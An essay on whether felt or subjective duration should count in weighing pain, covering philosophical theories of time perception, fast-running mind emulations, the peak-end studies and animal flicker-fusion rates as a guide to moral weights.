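Phillips and Arstila both think felt duration depends on the speed of thought. We are aware of both the world and our own thinking, and we notice how fast one goes compared with the other. Suppose you usually have two or three thoughts in the time it takes a glass to fall off a table. If fear makes you have a dozen, the fall seems to take far longer than it should. Mogensen calls this the cognitivist theory of felt duration, or cognitivism. It fits the result from the tower, because thoughts can speed up without eyesight improving.

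Phillips holds that we perceive how long an event lasts only relative to other things, including our own thoughts, and never in absolute terms. This would explain why survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. On this view, they perceive only that a great deal of thought took place during a short event. They can describe this as the world slowing down, if they assume their thoughts ran at the usual pace, or as their minds speeding up, if they assume the world did. If they instead perceived the world itself in slow motion, they should report thinking at their normal speed, and if they perceived their thoughts themselves as fast, they should report that the world looked normal.

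On Arstila's version, we notice our own speed indirectly, from how many times we can shift our attention or start to act while something is happening. We judge this against a sense of what is normal, which adjusts to circumstances. Coffee may speed up your thinking without making the world seem slow, because it takes effect gradually and your sense of what is normal adjusts along with it. Arstila mentions a patient with Parkinson's disease who moved extremely slowly but felt that his movements were normal. The clock on the ward wall seemed to him to be racing.

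According to cognitivism, how long a period feels to a fast emulation depends on how fast its surroundings run. Phillips discusses an imaginary planet on which everything happens twice as fast as on Earth, and argues that its inhabitants would experience durations exactly as we do, because their thoughts and their surroundings have sped up together. Likewise, an emulation running at k = 1,000 in an equally fast virtual world has no more felt duration per second than a human. But if we connect it to a camera in an ordinary room, its thoughts run a thousand times faster than anything it sees, and time should feel almost frozen.

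### Do racing thoughts make a pain worse?

Mogensen compares two people in equally intense pain for the same few seconds. One has racing thoughts, so the seconds seem to her like minutes. If cognitivism is right, the only difference between them is how fast her thoughts, memories and daydreams move compared with the events around her. He can't see why that alone would make her pain worse. People might think it does because they already believed that felt duration matters and have been told that this is what it is. But we looked for a theory because we didn't have a clear idea of felt duration to begin with. If the theory shows it to be something we wouldn't otherwise care about, he thinks we should stop caring about it.

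The example of the emulation with the camera supports his view. Suppose the emulation has a headache in its virtual world, and a technician switches on the camera. Its thoughts are now a thousand times faster than the events it perceives, but nothing about the headache has changed. If felt duration in the cognitivist's sense determined how bad the headache was, the technician would have made it a thousand times worse, and could undo the harm by switching the camera off.

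One might object that a description of pain in terms of nerve cells and chemicals also fails to move most people, yet nobody concludes that pain doesn't matter. Mogensen has two replies. First, it's controversial whether pain is just events in the brain, and only about half of philosophers seem to think it is. Second, those who do think so can try to explain why pain matters more from the inside than its neural description suggests, perhaps because introspection gives us a special kind of knowledge of it. Cognitivists can't explain felt duration the same way, because their view already describes it from the inside, as something we notice about our own thoughts.

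This seems right to me for thoughts that merely accompany a pain, but thoughts about the pain can change how much it hurts.

 

Attention, anticipation and a habit of expecting the worst all affect the intensity of pain, as Mogensen accepts. If your mind races while a dentist drills, you have more chances to think about the nerve the drill might hit. You also have more chances to think about something else, so faster thought could ease the pain or make it worse.

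Dread may explain why pains that seem long are often worse. In an early experiment described in *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, people tended to overestimate the time between two clicks when an electric shock followed. If dread stretches time and also makes pain more intense, the worst pains will tend to seem the longest, even if seeming long doesn't make them any worse. Dread doesn't always affect time in the same way, though. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports the opposite result for anxiety.

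### Experience as a series of frames

Another theory bases felt duration on perception. In the nineteenth century the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested that experience is a series of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a modern version. As Mogensen explains it, each frame presents a brief stretch of the world as a single present moment, and we experience its contents as lasting one unit of subjective time, so an event that fills twenty frames feels twice as long as one that fills ten.

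Merino-Rajme thinks we keep a rough count of the frames. Most of us aren't aware of any frames, but Mogensen thinks the theory doesn't require that awareness. More frames usually come with finer detail in time, so if you could suddenly see a fly adjust its course in mid-air, or a plant stem grow, you might realise that your frame rate had risen.

Some evidence suggests that vision works in frames. In films, wheels sometimes seem to spin backwards because, between one frame and the next, each spoke moves to just short of where the spoke ahead of it was. People can see the same illusion when they watch a spinning disc directly in steady light, which is hard to explain if vision is perfectly continuous.

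Mogensen also describes a 2020 study by Michael Herzog and colleagues, in which people watched a stream of vertical lines. Some lines had a small sideways offset, and two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When the researchers showed three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were much closer together. The result makes more sense if the brain collects information for about 450 milliseconds, produces a finished percept and starts again, so that the third offset arrives too late to be combined with the first two. If the brain were continuously combining what it had seen in the last 450 milliseconds, the third offset should have combined with the second.

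Other researchers connect frames to the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues (2020) passed weak alternating currents through people's scalps to speed up or slow down this rhythm. The participants learned the length of one stimulus and then said whether others lasted equally long. They judged durations as longer when the rhythm was faster and shorter when it was slower, as von Baer's theory would predict. But the experiment measured judged duration, so it doesn't show that anything felt longer.

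The two studies also suggest very different frame lengths. If a frame lasts 450 milliseconds, a ten-second pain contains about 22 of them, but if it lasts one cycle of the alpha rhythm, the pain contains 80 to 120. Frames may not have a standard length. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* describes a model in which the length of each perceptual moment depends on what the person is looking at. Mogensen notes that the psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence for frames and found it unpersuasive.

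Cognitivism and the frame theory could each be true of different cases. Racing thoughts may explain why time seems to slow down in accidents, where eyesight doesn't seem to improve, while frames may explain why some animals can see faster flicker than others. But the theories conflict when applied to emulations. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that humans have ten frames a second and that thoughts in an accident run five times faster than usual.

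| Who is having the experience | Subjective duration of one clock second | Speed of thought compared with perceived events | Frames in one clock second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human on an ordinary day | 1 second | normal | 10 |
| A human in an accident | 1 second | 5 times normal | 10 |
| An emulation at k = 1,000 in an equally fast virtual world | 1,000 seconds | normal | 10,000 |
| The same emulation watching an ordinary room | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 times normal | 10,000 |

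The frame theory matches subjective duration in every row, so it is the more promising theory for anyone who thinks fast minds suffer more per second. They would still have to explain why the number of frames matters.

### Finer detail

Mogensen considers two explanations. One is that a mind with more frames feels peaks of pain that a slower mind would blur. Suppose a pain alternates between an intensity of 9 and an intensity of 1, and spends equal time at each. A mind with short frames feels both levels, while a mind with long frames might feel a steady 5. The average is the same, but some philosophers think that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, so that an intensity of 10 is more than twice as bad as an intensity of 5. If badness is the square of intensity, for example, the average badness is

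(9² + 1²) / 2 = 41

for the mind that feels the peaks, and 5² = 25 for the mind that feels the average. The finer-grained pain is about 64% worse.

Nobody knows whether a blurred pain feels like the average of its parts. If a pain stays at 5 throughout, both minds feel a 5 and the extra frames make no difference. So this can't be a general reason to think more frames make pain worse.

It probably doesn't apply to most fast emulations either. When an emulation and its virtual body both run a thousand times faster, the pain signals fluctuate a thousand times faster too. Each frame then covers as much of the throb as it did at human speed, so the emulation feels no more detail. It would feel finer detail only if the signals came from something that hadn't sped up, such as a robot body.

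### Less unconscious time

The other explanation is that we might be unconscious between frames. Pain would then come in short bursts, and a higher frame rate could pack them closer together, which would clearly be worse because pain would fill more of each second.

We don't notice any such gaps, but Mogensen doesn't think this rules them out. An experience of something continuous may not itself be continuous, just as an experience of something round isn't itself round. Each burst could present the last fraction of a second as unbroken pain, and if these stretches overlapped, the pain would seem never to stop. Herzog and colleagues write as if there are gaps between percepts, but their results show at most that the contents of experience change in jumps, which could happen without gaps.

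Suppose there are gaps. Let x be the length of a burst and y the length of the gap after it. The share of time that the pain actually fills is

x / (x + y).

If the bursts stay the same length and the frame rate rises, the gaps shrink. The most that can happen is that they disappear, so that the pain fills all of the time. The largest possible increase is therefore

1 ÷ [x / (x + y)] = (x + y) / x = 1 + y/x.

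If the gaps between bursts of consciousness are as long as the bursts, closing them can at most double the pain. A mind could suffer a thousand times as much per second in this way only if ordinary consciousness filled just a thousandth of our waking lives.

| Length of gap | Conscious time in a 16-hour waking day | Largest possible increase in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the burst | 8 hours | 2 times |
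| 9 times the burst | 1 hour 36 minutes | 10 times |
| 999 times the burst | about 58 seconds | 1,000 times |
| 999,999 times the burst | about six hundredths of a second | 1,000,000 times |

We don't know x or y, or even whether y is above zero. But a thousandfold increase is possible only if people are conscious for less than a minute a day, and few would accept that they are.

Even these limits assume that bursts keep their length when the frame rate rises. Mogensen knows of no reason to think they would, and for an emulation there is a good reason to think they wouldn't. If the whole program runs k times faster, the bursts and the gaps both become k times shorter, and the share of time that pain fills is

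(x/k) / (x/k + y/k) = x / (x + y),

exactly as before. Running an emulation faster wouldn't close the gaps at all. A program could close them only if it changed how the mind worked, and the result would no longer be the same mind at a different speed.

More importantly, this explanation doesn't support the idea that felt duration matters. On this explanation, a pain is worse because it fills more clock time, so its badness still depends on objective duration. The explanation only corrects a mistake about how much of that time the pain fills.

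### Counting frames instead of timing them

The limit disappears if we count frames of pain and ignore how long each one lasts. An emulation at k = 1,000 has a thousand times as many frames of pain per second as a human, so it would suffer a thousand times as much, whatever the sizes of x and y. It may seem natural to treat a frame as the unit of pain if it is the smallest possible unit of experience.

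Mogensen replies that a mind could be conscious without having frames. Even if human experience is discrete, nothing in the nature of consciousness seems to require it. We would then need to say how many experiences a continuous mind has during a minute of pain, and there are three possible answers:

- It might have no definite number, in which case counting can't tell us how bad the pain is.
- It might have infinitely many, one for each instant. But a second contains as many instants as eight hours, so the count can't show that eight hours of pain are worse. Any pain in a continuous mind would also outweigh any finite number of frames in ours.
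- It might have exactly one, lasting until the mind next loses consciousness. Eight hours of unbroken pain would then be no worse than one second.

One could count frames in minds that have them and clock seconds in minds that don't. We would then need a conversion rate between frames and seconds, and it's hard to see how we would set one. If we used the human rate, so that ten frames equal one second, a continuous emulation at k = 1,000 would suffer a thousand times less per clock second than a discrete one at the same k, even though the two might behave identically and describe their headaches in the same words.

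Counting frames also gives a strange result within a single mind. Suppose engineers change an emulation so that it refreshes its sensation of pain a thousand times a second instead of ten, but leave its thoughts and reactions at human speed. A one-minute headache now has a hundred times as many frames, but the pain is steady, so the extra frames contain no new detail. The emulation still takes a minute to go through the headache, complains as much as before and remembers it the same way. It's hard to believe that the headache is now a hundred times worse.

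### Do these objections apply to processing speed?

Mogensen doesn't claim to have ruled out every theory of felt duration, and he challenges anyone who thinks felt duration matters to produce a better one. But a defender of the subjective-time view doesn't need such a theory, because the view relies only on the speed factor.

Most of the objections then no longer apply. The subjective-time view implies, as Mogensen holds, that switching on a camera doesn't make a headache worse, since k stays the same. It also implies that the accident victim's pain lasts a few seconds, provided that fear, like the stimulant drug discussed earlier, leaves k at 1. If engineers refresh a pain more often without running the mind faster, k is still 1 and the headache still lasts a minute.

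The limit of 1 + y/x doesn't apply either. It restricts how much clock time pain can fill, and on the subjective-time view clock time is not the right measure. Continuous minds cause no difficulty, because k is the relative rate of two processes, and we don't have to divide either process into units to compare their rates. We can play a vinyl record, which is continuous, at twice the speed, just as we can a film, which is made of separate frames.

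Mogensen's question about why the proposed quantity should matter does carry over. It doesn't seem enough to answer that a faster emulation performs more computations per second. Two programs could produce the same headache, with one taking twice as many steps because its code is inefficient, and the extra steps surely wouldn't make the headache twice as bad. Mogensen notes that the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has also considered and rejected several attempts to explain felt duration by how densely a mind processes information.

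A defender could say that the amount of mental life that takes place is what matters, and that the number of steps is only a rough guide to it. We can easily apply this to two runs of one emulation by checking how far each has got through the same headache. But this doesn't explain why getting through more of a headache in a second should mean suffering more in that second, when the pain is no more intense at any moment. To explain that, we would need to know whether a stretch of experience contains an amount of pain, the way a stretch of pipe contains an amount of water.

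## Does a stretch of experience contain a definite amount of pain?

People who measure pain usually assume that a stretch of experience contains a definite amount of it. They add up how good or bad the experience is at each moment, using the integral ∫ E(t) dt that Kalish wanted to amend. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) derives this method from three rules that are hard to reject. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience makes it no better or worse. Feeling better at some moment never makes the whole worse. Replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. Anyone who accepts these rules has to add up the momentary ratings over time, though the ratings may need rescaling first, for instance if a pain rated 8 is more than twice as bad as a pain rated 4. The total then depends only on how much time the person spends at each level, not on the order of the moments.

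The rules don't specify which clock measures that time. The proof works whether t is in wall-clock seconds or seconds of the subject's own time. The two are the same for humans, but the choice matters for a fast emulation. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that traces a person's level of pleasure on a surface moving at a steady speed, so that the area under the curve gives the quantity of happiness. If an emulation at k = 1,000 has a headache lasting ten subjective hours, a machine in our room would record it for only 36 seconds, while a machine in the emulation's equally fast virtual world would record it for ten hours and leave a trace with a thousand times the area.

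### Two one-hour pains

In *Subjective Duration*, Geoffrey Lee (2013) imagines a choice between two sessions of pain. Both last an hour by the clock, and the pain is equally intense throughout, but during one of them all the processing in your brain will run at double speed. Lee thinks common sense favours the session at ordinary speed, because the other would be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. He also thinks a subjectively shorter pain would still be better in this way if it lasted longer by the clock, although it might use up more of your day.

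Lee thinks this intuition, which seems to support the subjective-time view, rests on a mistake. We assume that a stretch of experience has a built-in felt duration, which he calls phenomenal duration. This property would be part of what the experience is like, belong to the stretch as a whole, and let us measure the stretch, at least roughly, by how long it feels. If experiences had it, we could add up pain over felt duration. Lee gives three arguments that they don't.

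### Against a built-in felt duration

If you see a series of identical pictures and then a different one, all shown for the same time, the different one seems to last longer. If this happened because your stream of experience had stretched, everything else in the stream should seem to last longer too. But Lee cites evidence from Pariyadath and Eagleman that an odd sound in a series of sounds did not make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly. Someone could reply that each sense has its own felt duration, but they would then have to say how many separately stretching streams a person has.

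Speeding up an emulation would speed up its sight, hearing and pain by the same factor, so this evidence doesn't rule out that its felt duration would stretch. But it weakens one reason for believing in a built-in felt duration, which is that human time illusions seem to show it stretching.

Lee's main argument is about how we experience one thing as coming after another. William James observed that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. If one note has gone completely from your mind by the time you hear the next, you won't hear a melody. Phillips explains in *The significance of temporal experience* that many philosophers have concluded that you must be aware of both notes at once.

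Lee accepts this. On his view, you have a single experience that presents one note as earlier than the other, much as a timeline on one page can represent a century. The first half of that experience isn't itself an experience of the first note. He calls this the Atomic view. His main reason is that the brain receives information spread out over time and has to combine it. To detect that a dot is moving to the right, for example, it must compare where the dot is with where it was. Lee thinks the experience of motion comes from the result of this comparison, which represents the whole movement at once. He leaves the full defence to other work, so his argument here depends on assuming the view is true.

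On the unit view, an hour of pain is a long series of these experiences. They take some time to occur and may overlap, so the view doesn't require the separate frames discussed earlier. Within each one, events can seem to last a certain time, but the series has no feel beyond that of the individual experiences. The hour as a whole therefore has no built-in felt duration.

The amount of information that passes through a mind doesn't seem to be a good measure of how long an experience feels. Lee thinks the brain might use information flow to keep time, as you might guess how long you have been on a train from how many pages you have read. But a mind with no internal clock could take in plenty of information and have no sense of duration, and another could keep time with a dedicated clock that ignored the information. Hearing resolves time much more finely than vision, yet time doesn't seem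 to pass more slowly in what we hear. Closing your eyes shuts out a great deal of information but doesn't make time seem to speed up. Lee makes the same objection to cognitivism, which explains felt duration by the amount of conscious thought. The thoughts would produce no sense of duration unless something in the brain kept track of them.

This seems right about felt duration, but Lee allows that information flow may be an interesting measure of how much experience someone has. A defender of the subjective-time view who cares about the amount of mental life could agree with everything he says about clocks in the brain.

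### Quickly and Slowly

The unit view leads to what Lee calls a paradox. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, whose senses both work properly. A one-second sound feels to Slowly the way a two-second sound feels to Quickly. The names describe how fast the world seems to go, so Slowly has the faster internal clock, like an emulation at k = 2 watching an ordinary room.

Now suppose that Quickly and Slowly each have five minutes of pain at the same constant intensity. Both feel pain of that intensity at every moment, even though time passes twice as fast for Quickly. If an experience is only a series of units, and the units all match, then the two pains don't differ in themselves, though we might expect Slowly's to be worse. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes, and may think the pain has lasted longer, but Lee counts these as facts about what surrounds the pain.

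The same reasoning applies to one ordinary person. We can pair each moment of a five-minute pain with the moment three times as far into a fifteen-minute pain, and the pain will feel the same at both. Lee denies that clock time is part of what pain is like. If that's right, the longer pain doesn't differ intrinsically from the shorter one either. Mogensen used such a pairing to show that matching moments don't make two pains equally bad. Lee instead concludes that the pains lack an intrinsic difference we thought they had.

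The choice between the one-hour sessions shows why this is hard to avoid. The pain in the sped-up hour matches the pain in one ordinary hour at every moment if we compare them by the clock. It also matches the pain in two ordinary hours at every moment if we pair each sped-up minute with the two minutes that the same processing would normally take. So if matching pains were equally bad, the sped-up hour would be as bad as one ordinary hour and also as bad as two, which would make one ordinary hour of pain as bad as two.

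Someone who holds the objective-time view can avoid the problem by trusting only the comparison by the clock, and someone who holds the subjective-time view can avoid it by trusting only the comparison with two ordinary hours. One reason to prefer the comparison with two ordinary hours is that you would have the same thoughts in them as in the sped-up hour, get bored at the same point and try the same ways of distracting yourself. The comparison by the clock matches only the pain. But this is a reason only if the badness of a pain depends partly on the mental life around it, and Mogensen found it hard to believe that racing thoughts affect how bad a pain is.

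An example adapted from Lee suggests that a pain contains no sign of its own speed. Slowly watches a film that lasts an hour, and Quickly watches the same film slowed down to two hours. Slowly's experience after half an hour is like Quickly's after an hour, and so on to the end. Their experiences run at different rates, but nothing in either experience reveals its rate. To multiply a pain by the speed of the mind that has it, we therefore have to get the speed from outside the experience.

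A perfectly steady pain is the hardest case for the subjective-time view, and few real pains are perfectly steady. Take a throbbing pain that, at human speed, spends one second at an intensity of 8 and the next at 2. In ten seconds of clock time a human goes through five throbs and an emulation at k = 1,000 goes through 5,000. Each of them spends five seconds at 8 and five at 2, so by clock time both pains come to

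(8 × 5) + (2 × 5) = 50.

It's much harder to believe that these two pains are equally bad. The emulation has had 5,000 throbs, each just like one of the human's, and pairing the two pains by clock time doesn't make them match throughout. A stretch of experience can contain a definite number of throbs even if it contains no definite amount of pain.

### How long it seemed afterwards

Even if experiences have no built-in felt duration, it seems obvious that they do. Lee thinks this is because we look back on them. After five minutes of pain, you have an impression of how long it has lasted, and Slowly would have the impression of a longer pain than Quickly would. According to Lee's Retrospective View, this impression is the closest thing to felt duration that a long experience has.

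An emulation's impression of how long a pain lasted would follow subjective duration. Every copy of Simone would remember her migraine as lasting about ten hours, whatever the speed of the computer. But Lee doesn't think this impression makes a pain bad. If a doctor promised that your operation would hurt just as much as before but would seem very short afterwards, that would hardly reassure you. Some anaesthetics are said to work by erasing the memory of pain without preventing it, which people find disturbing for the same reason. Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster he uses, but he is still worse off when he uses the faulty one.

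The impression can also change, so that a pain seems endless a minute after it stops and fairly short the next day. Someone in agony may lose track of time completely and have no impression at all. We would then have several answers to how long the pain was, or none. Lee accepts these consequences. He says that nothing we find by introspection directly contradicts his view, and that we make a natural theoretical assumption when we suppose that five minutes of pain differs intrinsically from an hour of it. If he is right, our preference for the shorter pain may have no basis in the experiences themselves. That would be a problem for nearly all theories of welfare, since they give some weight to how much pain a life contains.

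In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people put a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand but kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one. This may seem to show that people don't care much about how long a pain lasts.

Of the 32 participants, 21 reported that the pain eased during the extra half-minute. Their average rating fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14, and 17 of these 21 chose the longer trial. By the integral, this was a mistake, because the extra time added pain and took nothing away from the first minute. If the pain fell steadily, it added about 190 points, where one point is one second at a rating of 1. But people's memories of a pain tend to follow the average of its worst moment and its end, which Kahneman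 and colleagues call the peak-end rule. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, this average was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one.

Memories of medical procedures follow the same pattern. In a study of colonoscopies, which lasted 23 minutes on average, patients' later ratings of how bad the procedure had been correlated strongly with the peak-end average (0.67) and almost not at all with the procedure's length (0.03). In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The added minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did.

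Length may still matter. Most people in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had been longer, and they all took their hands out as soon as they could. When Varey and Kahneman described two such episodes side by side, people almost always chose the one with less pain. Lee also cites a study by Read and Loewenstein in which people choosing between future pains treated them as worse in proportion to their length. So people seem to think length matters when they attend to it, even though the feeling they get from a memory doesn't reflect it. We also can't learn from these experiments which clock to use, because every participant's brain ran at human speed.

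### If experience itself unfolds in time

Philosophers who reject the unit view think that the experience of a melody has parts, just as the melody does. You hear the first note, then the second, and these two hearings form one experience spread out in time. Phillips traces this process view to an 1897 article by the psychologist William Stern, who dismissed as dogma the claim that we must be aware of both notes at once. Barry Dainton, the best-known recent defender of the process view, sees it as an advantage that the view gives experience the structure it seems to have. Brian O'Shaughnessy added that even when you watch something that never changes, your seeing it is renewed at every instant.

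If that is true of a steady pain, fifteen minutes of it contain everything that five minutes contain, plus ten more minutes of the same. The longer pain is a bigger event, so it makes sense to say it contains more pain. On this point, the process view is much closer to what we ordinarily believe.

The process view doesn't tell us how to measure the parts, however. They might have only clock duration, in which case Slowly and Quickly suffer equally. Or they might also have a built-in felt duration, in which case Slowly could suffer twice as much. Lee grants that the process view combines easily with felt duration, and says Dainton accepts both, or something close to it. But one can accept the process view without accepting built-in felt duration.

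Phillips's version doesn't give a more definite answer, even though he thinks that the structure of an experience in time corresponds to the structure of what it presents. If this meant that hearing a one-second sound always took one second by the clock, his view wouldn't fit fast emulations. An emulation at k = 1,000 sees a virtual mug take 0.4 seconds to fall, but its experience of the fall takes 0.4 milliseconds. Phillips avoids this problem because he thinks that we perceive durations only relative to one another and to our own thoughts, and these proportions are the same at every speed. But the proportions don't determine whether the emulation has a thousand times as much pain as a human in each second, or the same amount.

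| How to measure a steady pain | 15 ordinary minutes compared with 5 | 5 clock minutes at k = 1,000 compared with 5 ordinary minutes |
|---|---|---|
| By what it is like at each moment (unit view) | no difference | no difference |
| By the clock | 3 times as much pain | the same amount |
| By built-in felt duration | 3 times as much | 1,000 times as much, if felt duration keeps pace with processing |
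| By subjective duration | 3 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

Lee's 2013 paper circulated as a draft. He returned to the subject in a 2017 handbook chapter, *Making Sense of Subjective Time*, which considers whether we experience durations relative to the speed of some process in our heads. According to Phillips, who edited the handbook, Lee finds serious difficulties with such proposals and leaves the puzzle open.

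Lee (2017) responds to a book by the philosopher Simon Prosser in *Explaining away temporal flow*. He accepts that the way a mind is organised settles what its experiences of duration are like, which agrees with the claim that all of Simone's copies have the same experiences. But he adds that a theory of these experiences must explain how they put durations on a scale, so that one wait can seem twice as long as another. Prosser's theory relies on the different roles durations play for us, such as the internal states they cause, and Lee sees no reason why these roles alone should form a scale. He can't see how Prosser could supply a scale without appealing to the rate of some process in the brain, though he admits that this process is hard to identify.

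A defender of the subjective-time view doesn't need to find that process. The factor of a thousand comes from k, which depends on how fast the program runs, not on how long anything feels. The claim that we should add up pain over subjective duration is then a moral judgement. The objective-time view also depends on a moral judgement. If Lee is right that clock time is no part of what pain is like, then fifteen minutes of steady pain are worse than five because of something the sufferer doesn't feel.

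## How can the speeds of unlike minds be compared?

For two runs of one emulation, k is easy to find. You can take any stretch of its life, such as a headache, and divide the time it lasts on the slow run by the time it lasts on the fast one. You don't have to define or count thoughts. If the fast run takes a tenth of the time, heartbeats, nerve signals, daydreams and throbs of pain all happen ten times as often, so k is 10 whichever of them you count.

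For any process i that goes on in two minds, we can define the ratio

rᵢ = (rate of process i in the first mind) / (rate of process i in the second mind).

When the two minds are the same program at different speeds, every rᵢ equals k. When the minds have different designs, the ratios differ, and some don't exist because one mind lacks the process. Engineers could create the same problem by making only an emulation's visual system ten times faster. Compared with the original, the new version would have a ratio of 10 for sight and 1 for everything else. To give the whole mind a single speed, we would need a rule for weighing sight against the rest.

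The subjective-time view needs a rule like this if it is to cover minds other than emulations.

### The missing unit

One obvious rule is to compare how much mental activity each mind gets through in a second. Phillips uses this idea to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents, when an unusually large amount of thought happens in a short period. Mogensen objects that nobody has said what an amount of thought is. Between humans this may not matter much, because our minds are similar enough that "twice as many thoughts" means roughly the same thing for each of us. But the less alike two minds are, the more the comparison is like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

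We could try counting information instead. Lee distinguishes four things that "information" might mean here:

- How improbable the experience was. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A headache that you thought had a one in two chance of starting carries 1 bit, and one that you thought had a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10. Nobody would say that the surprising headache contains ten times as much headache.
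- How large the brain's representation is, measured for example by how many yes-or-no questions you would need to ask to find out what the person is perceiving.
- How fine the detail is, in space or in time.
- How many events the experience contains that the brain could use as cues to the passage of time.

Lee doesn't claim that all four are well defined for every kind of experience. They can also diverge. The static on an untuned television, for example, is almost completely unpredictable, so it carries a lot of information in Shannon's sense, but it contains few distinct events to keep time by.

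Another approach is to look for a clock inside each mind and compare the clocks. Simon Prosser considered the idea that we experience durations relative to some process in our heads but, as Lee reports, rejected it because it's so hard to say which process that would be. There may be no single process even in humans. Lee's earlier paper cites evidence that the brain has separate timing mechanisms for different senses and for different lengths of time.

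Prosser's examples avoid the difficulty. One is your twin on "Slow Earth", whose mind has the same organisation as yours but runs more slowly. Another is a person whose brain is built like ours but works faster throughout. Both are like emulations run at different speeds, so all the ratios between their speeds and ours are the same.

### Flickering lights

Researchers have tried hardest to compare the speeds of unlike minds in animals, where they at least have something to measure. A lamp switching on and off appears to flicker until it switches fast enough to seem steady. The rate at which the flicker disappears, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency, is around 60 Hz (cycles per second) for humans.

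In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, Boström and colleagues (2016) trained small birds to tell a flickering lamp from a constant one, then raised the flicker rate until the birds could no longer tell them apart. Pied flycatchers could detect flicker at up to 146 Hz, with an average of 138 Hz across eight birds. The systematic review *A flashing light may not be that flashy* collected 200 such limits for 156 species and found the highest in a beetle and the lowest in a snail.

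The table's third column divides each animal's threshold by the human 60 Hz. The last column shows how much equally intense human pain would match ten minutes of the animal's pain if we treated that ratio as k.

| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Ratio to a human | Ten minutes of pain would count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 0.25 | 2.5 minutes |
| Human | 60 Hz | 1 | 10 minutes |
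| Short-eared owl | 70 Hz | 1.2 | about 12 minutes |
| Ground squirrel | 120 Hz | 2 | 20 minutes |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 Hz | 2.4 | about 24 minutes |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3.3–5.8 | about 33 to 58 minutes |

Some researchers write as if the ratio worked like k. Boström and colleagues published a video of two flies slowed to 40% of normal speed, and its caption describes it as what a flycatcher sees. On the same reasoning, Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that the world might look about four times faster than usual to us if we saw it as a leatherback turtle does.

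Schukraft examines the case for this in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* Seeing in finer slices of time takes energy, so evolution should favour it only in animals that can make use of what they see. Small animals with fast metabolisms can turn and dodge quickly, so they should benefit most. Healy and colleagues (2013) tested this across a wide range of vertebrates in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* and found that flicker thresholds tend to be higher in animals with faster metabolisms and lower in heavier ones.

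That only explains why some animals see quickly. Schukraft connects fast vision to faster experience by adding that some useful responses need conscious decisions. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to work out whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow in time and which alarm call to give. It would do better with more conscious time to choose, so selection for faster vision should tend to bring faster experience too. A tsetse fly also sees very quickly, but its behaviour is probably much more rigid. Faster vision might just set off its reflexes sooner, perhaps without any conscious experience.

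Several steps in the argument could fail, and Schukraft thinks there is only about a 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track the speed of experience. That estimate applies only to animals that live in fairly bright light, rely heavily on vision and behave flexibly.

The better-known figure of about 70%, from Schukraft's main report for Rethink Priorities, is the probability of the broader claim that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways. It rests on people's reports that time can speed up or slow down, and on general differences between animals in behaviour, nervous systems and how finely their senses resolve time. The two estimates are reasonably consistent. Flicker can't track differences that don't exist, so if they do exist, the chance that flicker tracks them in suitable animals is about 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%.

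Schukraft estimates from 13 possible measures of speed that any differences are at most a hundredfold, with humans near the middle, so speeds would fall between about a tenth of ours and ten times ours. Songbirds and honeybees would be two to ten times as fast as us. A ranking by speed would therefore be very different from a ranking by brain size, with a honeybee, which has only about a million neurons, well above an elephant.

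Mogensen mentions that an assassin fly can process an image and prepare a response in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while our light-sensitive cells need 30 to 60 just to start signalling to the brain. His lower figure of 10 to 30% comes from doubt that felt duration matters, not from doubt about the biology. He therefore concludes in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that we should give small, fast animals such as the flycatcher less weight than Schukraft's view suggests, and slow ones such as the turtle more.

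If the only options were clock time and the flicker ratio, someone with 70% confidence in the flicker ratio would count ten minutes of a flycatcher's pain as about 20 human minutes on average. Someone with 20% confidence would count it as about 13. These estimates differ by a factor of about one and a half, and even for the fastest insects in the table the factor is only a little over two. That is probably smaller than our uncertainty about how intense a bird's pain is, or whether a fly feels any. For digital minds the factors could be far larger.

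### What flicker leaves out

Flicker thresholds fall in dim light, but time doesn't seem to pass faster when you enter a dark room. Schukraft reduces this problem by using the highest threshold that an animal reaches under any conditions, but the choice of conditions still affects the comparison. Boström and colleagues put the human threshold at 50 to 100 Hz, depending on the size of the light. A flycatcher is 2.9 times as fast as a human if the human threshold is 50 Hz, and 1.5 times as fast if it is 100 Hz.

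The result also depends on where you measure. Some researchers train an animal to respond to flicker, and others record the electrical response of its retina. Tests with trained animals often give lower figures, presumably because an eye can respond to flicker that the animal doesn't see. What the animal sees is surely the better guide to the speed of its experience.

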